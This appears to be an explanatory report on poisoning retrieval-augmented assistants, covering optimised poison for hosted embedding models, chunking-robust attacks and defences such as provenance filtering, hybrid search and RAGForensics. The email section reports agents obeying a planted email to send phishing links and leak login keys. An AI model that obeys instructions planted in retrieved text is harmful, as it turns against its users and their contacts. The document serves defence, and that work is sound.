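A company that uses a hosted embedding model sends text to a provider and receives vectors, without the access to weights and gradients it would have if it ran its own open retriever. Chang, Bao and colleagues could likewise obtain vectors but not parameters or gradients when they tested hosted models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026). *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a University of Mississippi campus assistant that combines an OpenAI embedding model with GPT-3.5.

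| Defence | Self-hosted open retriever | Hosted embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection against clean documents | Yes | Yes, using the returned vectors |
| RAGPart | Yes | Yes, if the company runs its own vector database |
| RAGMask | Yes | Yes, but with many extra calls per question |
| ProGRank and GMTP | Yes | Only with a surrogate retriever |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Only if the provider lets customers retrain the model in this way |
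| TrustRAG, RAGDefender, GuardRAG and RobustRAG's keyword version | Yes | Yes |

A hosted embedding model therefore rules out few defences completely. A hosted search service that returns only passages, or a hosted generator that doesn't expose its attention weights, is more restrictive.

Attackers can download an open retriever, and they can also open an account with a commercial embedding service and get vectors from the same model the company uses.

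### Attacking a hosted model without gradients

Chang and colleagues first tested whether malicious text gets retrieved if the attacker doesn't adapt it to the question. They used 11 standard search corpora, including medical abstracts, financial questions and Wikipedia articles, with 100 ordinary questions for each. For each question they added one text telling the generator to answer "Yes" whatever the question. The retriever never returned this text in the top five.

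That result is for text unrelated to the question, and it is weak evidence about false passages on the right subject, which are similar to the question without any optimisation. PoisonedRAG's false passages, for example, often reached the top five even without the target question prepended to them. A document that gives a false bank account for a named supplier would have the same advantage.

Chang and colleagues then made the unrelated text retrievable by adding a short string of words to the front. Their method gets vectors for many candidate strings from the embedding service and concentrates its search on those whose vectors are closest to the question's. It needs no gradients, but it makes up to 150,000 requests per question, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. The target company would see none of this traffic, because the attacker uses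 a separate account.

Adding ten or fewer tokens made the retriever return the text for nearly every question in seven of the corpora. On harder corpora such as MS-MARCO, adding around 15 tokens typically gave success rates above 80%. On the financial corpus, the attack succeeded for 90% to 100% of questions with each of eight embedding models, so the larger and commercial models were no safer.

The attack's success varied with how similar the competing documents were to the question, but not visibly with the size of the corpus. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity between each question and its fifth-ranked clean document, which the malicious text has to outscore to reach the top five. On a medical corpus where this similarity averaged 0.64, the attack always worked. On MS-MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed. A company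 is therefore probably most exposed on subjects with few relevant documents, such as the payment details of a small supplier.

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret gives some protection. Text that Chang and colleagues optimised for other models ranked in the top five results from OpenAI's model for at most 30% of the financial questions. But text optimised for OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the eight models, including OpenAI's own. An insider may also know which model the company uses, or find its name in the assistant's technical documentation.

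### When the assistant can send email

Chang and colleagues also tested an assistant that searches a mailbox, using real emails from the energy company Enron. They wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask and added one malicious email for each. The setup resembles EchoLeak, an earlier incident they cite, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without any action by the user.

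The optimised emails reached the top five almost every time, but they rarely changed the assistant's answer. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 2% to 16% of runs, depending on how the researchers wrote the email. It was far more likely to misuse its tools, and sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs when an email contained that instruction.

Dividing the work among several agents made them more likely to run the attacker's code. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in at most 4% of runs, but a group of GPT-4o agents did so in up to 80%, sending the user's private login keys to the attacker. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from another agent, and never saw the email that led to it. A company can reduce this risk, even without detecting poison, by not giving a question-answering assistant permission to send email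 or run code.

### An attack on 156,777 vendor documents

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested poisoning on 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. The three scenarios were bypassing a VPN, bypassing a firewall rule and evading software that detects attacks on computers. Poison written for general security texts failed in all three. New documents that Thornton optimised using the deployed embedding model ranked first or second in all three.

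Thornton attributes the first failure partly to the vendor's distinctive vocabulary, product names and formatting. But the generic poison was also written for a different embedding model, so the test can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model. With only three scenarios, even three successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% (one-sided 95% confidence limit).

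The deployed model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is openly available. Self-hosting it gave the vendor access to gradients, but an attacker who knew the model's name could download it too.

Thornton recommends hybrid search, which combines embedding similarity with BM25, a standard method of scoring documents by the words they share with a question. The company can use BM25 alongside a hosted embedding model because it holds the text. Thornton tested 50 attacks on about 68,000 posts from a security forum. Each attack used a pair of documents, one apparently harmless and one containing harmful instructions. Both documents appeared in the top five results for 38% of the attacks with embedding search and for none with hybrid search.

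Hybrid search did much worse once the attacker also optimised for keywords, returning both documents in all 25 trials, although these used a smaller sample of 2,000 posts. Thornton reports a success rate of only 20% to 44% because he also requires the documents to stay out of most results for harmless questions. Meeting that requirement makes poison harder to notice, but an attacker can mislead the person who asks the target question without it. Hybrid search is also unlikely to stop fluent poison that repeats the question, because such text already contains the right keywords.

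### What document processing does to poison

Chunking can split a poisoned text, and employees may phrase the same question differently. *Confundo* tests how much these ordinary conditions weaken poisoning attacks. Its main experiments used chunks of 128 tokens and gave the generator the three highest-ranked chunks.

Earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, were much less effective in this system. When users also reworded the questions, the attacks' success rates fell by a further 40% to 50%. The researchers warn that a company that tests its assistant with these attacks may overestimate how safe the assistant is.

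The Confundo attack is trained to survive splitting and rewording, and its success rate fell by only 7% when users reworded the questions. On questions about the Harry Potter books, it succeeded 88% of the time with Llama 3 8B as the generator, compared with 54% for the next-best attack. It used one text per question, averaging about 31 words. With a reranker, it still succeeded 78% of the time.

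The attacker in these tests had no access to the target system and could not query it. Retrievers that were not used to train the attack, including a keyword search and an open-source hybrid engine, still returned the attacker's text almost every time. None of the retrievers was a commercial hosted model, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work on one.

### Who can write to each source

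Whether the company has a trusted clean corpus depends on who can write to each source. The table shows a plausible arrangement, though permissions differ between companies.

| Source | Who can add text | Use as a clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| Approved policies | A few named owners | Good, if someone else reviews changes |
| Staff wiki | Most employees | Only for versions that someone has checked |
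| Shared files | Anyone with access to the folder | Poor, unless few people can edit the folder |
| Support tickets | Staff, and customers through forms or email | Poor |
| Supplier documents | The supplier, or someone using its account | Poor for the supplier's own claims |

Support tickets are easy to overlook because they sit in an internal system. If the software adds incoming messages automatically, a stranger can write to the corpus by sending a complaint.

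A version history can show which account changed a page and when, but not whether the account's owner made the change or whether the new text is true. Its main use for detection is to recover text from before a known break-in. If an attacker took over an account on 1 March, the company can build a reference set from February's versions. The company can't do this if it doesn't know when the attack began, or if the attacker is an employee who has been editing the wiki for years.

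Review gives better evidence, but only about what the reviewer checked. Someone who checks only a page's spelling before approving it has not verified the bank account number on it. The company could record the specific check, such as a member of the finance team confirming the number by telephone on a certain date, and require a new check whenever the number changes.

Even a clean set of policies would be a poor reference for detecting outliers among tickets, which contain typos, greetings and pasted error messages, so the company would need to vet a sample from each source.

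### Using permissions and provenance instead of judging content

A company can block some poisoning by controlling where documents come from. In the bank account example, it could let the assistant take payment details only from the finance system. A wiki page with a different number would then have no effect.

The company needs to control who can write to the knowledge base, as well as who can read it. Many companies would want the assistant to search only the files that the user is allowed to open. That protects confidential information and limits the damage from a poisoned file in one team's folder, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned file that the attacker has shared with everyone.

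The assistant may be able to write to its own sources. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies assistants connected to a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relationships between them. Such connections often use one shared login that can write as well as read. Making the login read-only usually takes a single configuration change, works with any language model and causes no false positives. This blocks only writes made through that login, so attackers can still poison the graph through document imports or an administrator's account.

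A company can also record a document's provenance (where it came from and who approved it). *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that accepted only documents on an approved list. The list identified each document by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the document. The filter was the most effective layer of the defence, although it did not examine the meaning of the text.

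The filter blocked every poisoned chunk, but some attacks still succeeded. The system, LightRAG, also builds a knowledge graph from the documents and gives the generator descriptions from it. The successful attacks all worked through these descriptions, which LightRAG had written from poisoned documents before the filter ran. The wording of a genuine amendment that was not on the list also reached the generator through these descriptions, in 14 of 16 test items.

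The company therefore has to check provenance before it indexes a document, or attach the provenance record to everything the software derives from the document, such as summaries and graph entries. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly calls for systems to keep provenance from the document's arrival to the answer, and notes that vector databases often store little information about whether a document is trustworthy.

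An approved list can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine one, and employees may need new documents most. The list also depends on the people who approve documents. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites an experiment on false numerical claims in which an insider could sign documents as valid. In that experiment, a defence that relied only on provenance stopped no more attacks than no defence. Requiring a second person to approve changes to payment details would help, because the attacker would need two accounts or an accomplice.

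### False alarms in a large corpus

Screening a whole corpus for poison is difficult even with a good detector. Suppose ten of the vendor's 156,777 documents are poisoned, and the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 1,568 clean documents, so only 9 of 1,577 alerts, or 0.6%, are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 131 hours.

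The next table keeps the miss rate the same and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,568 | 9 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 157 | 9 of 10 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 16 | 9 of 10 | 36% |

A stricter threshold also misses more poison. Thornton tested a detector that flags documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 67% of the poison among Wikipedia articles but only 17% on the security forum. At a 17% detection rate, it would catch fewer than two of the ten poisoned vendor documents, and about 10% of its alerts would be correct.

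Blocking every flagged document automatically would save the reviewers' time but remove about 1,568 sound documents from the assistant.

Using provenance to choose which documents to screen can raise the share of alerts that are real. If all ten poisoned documents are among 5,000 supplier documents, screening only those 5,000 would produce about 50 false alarms and nine real ones, so 15% of the alerts would be real. But the company would miss anything an employee had planted elsewhere. Screening documents as they arrive spreads out the work. If employees and suppliers add or change 200 documents a day, a 1% false-positive rate means about two false alarms a day.

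### Tracing a wrong answer with RAGForensics

A company can also wait until someone reports a wrong answer and then look for the documents that caused it. This is too late for the first victim, but the company has to examine only documents related to one question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a tool for this, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It needs the reported question, the wrong answer and access to the whole corpus. It can use a hosted retriever and a hosted language model because it only has to query them.

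RAGForensics takes the following steps:

1. It retrieves the top five documents for the reported question.
2. A language model reads each one and judges whether it encourages the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the documents that do and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has found five documents that do not encourage the answer.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have inserted more than five texts. Removing only those in the first set of results would let the next ones take their place.

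Zhang and colleagues tested 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG's black-box attack.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| MS-MARCO | 0.8% | 2.3% |

These false-positive rates are similar to the 1% in the screening example, but they do much less harm. With five poisoned texts, RAGForensics might examine ten documents, five of them clean. At a 2.4% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about one clean document for every eight reports.

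RAGForensics also withstood two attacks designed to fool the judging model. It missed at most 2.3% of the poisoned texts when they claimed to support the correct answer, and at most 4.7% when they included the correct answer alongside the false one. Chen and colleagues later replaced the judging model with three small open ones, and RAGForensics detected poisoning in 85% to 99% of cases. A company that won't send internal documents to an outside language model may therefore get weaker results.

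Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to tell whether poison caused the error. The company removes the flagged documents and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the mistake probably came from the language model's own knowledge. If it changes, the flagged documents may still not be poisoned, since an old price list, for example, would also encourage a wrong answer.

### RAGOrigin and poison further down the ranking

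RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, comes from the same research group. It also needs a reported wrong answer and access to the corpus, but it relies less on a language model to judge each document. It ranks the documents by similarity to the question and tests them in batches, for example five at a time. For each batch, the generator answers the question using only those documents. RAGOrigin stops when half of the batches tested so far have not produced the wrong answer.

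Suppose an attacker inserted seven texts, and they are the seven highest-ranked documents. The first batch of five contains five of them and the second contains the other two, so both batches produce the wrong answer. The third and fourth batches don't produce it, so RAGOrigin stops after 20 documents.

It then scores each of the 20 documents on three measures:

- the similarity of its embedding to the question's embedding
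- how well it helps a language model predict the words of the question
- how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer

RAGOrigin puts the measures on a common scale, averages them and uses K-means to split the documents into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average score as poisoned, so nobody has to set a threshold. The last two measures require token probabilities, which come from an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B if the company's generator is closed.

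Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks. They report that it identified poisoned texts more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including RAGForensics, which they found unreliable when the attacker disguised the link between a text and the wrong answer. But K-means always produces two groups, so RAGOrigin could flag clean documents as poisoned if the wrong answer had another cause. The company should rule out other causes before acting on the result.

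### The limits of waiting for reports

Both tools depend on someone noticing the mistake. A false account number looks like a real one, and the clerk may learn of the error only when the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. If each person who sees a false answer has a 5% chance of recognising and reporting it, 14 people have to see it before the chance of a report passes 50%.

RAGForensics also depends on honest reports, because it looks for documents that support the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. If an employee reports a correct answer as wrong, the tool will flag the documents that state it. An attacker could use false reports to get accurate documents deleted, so a company should hide flagged documents from the assistant, rather than delete them, until someone has checked them.

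If the check confirms an attack, the company can use provenance records to search beyond the reported question. Suppose the false account number came from a wiki page edited by one user account. The company can review everything else that user account wrote, including any poison for questions that nobody has asked yet. It can then restore the earlier versions of the affected pages and remove the poisoned chunks from the index.
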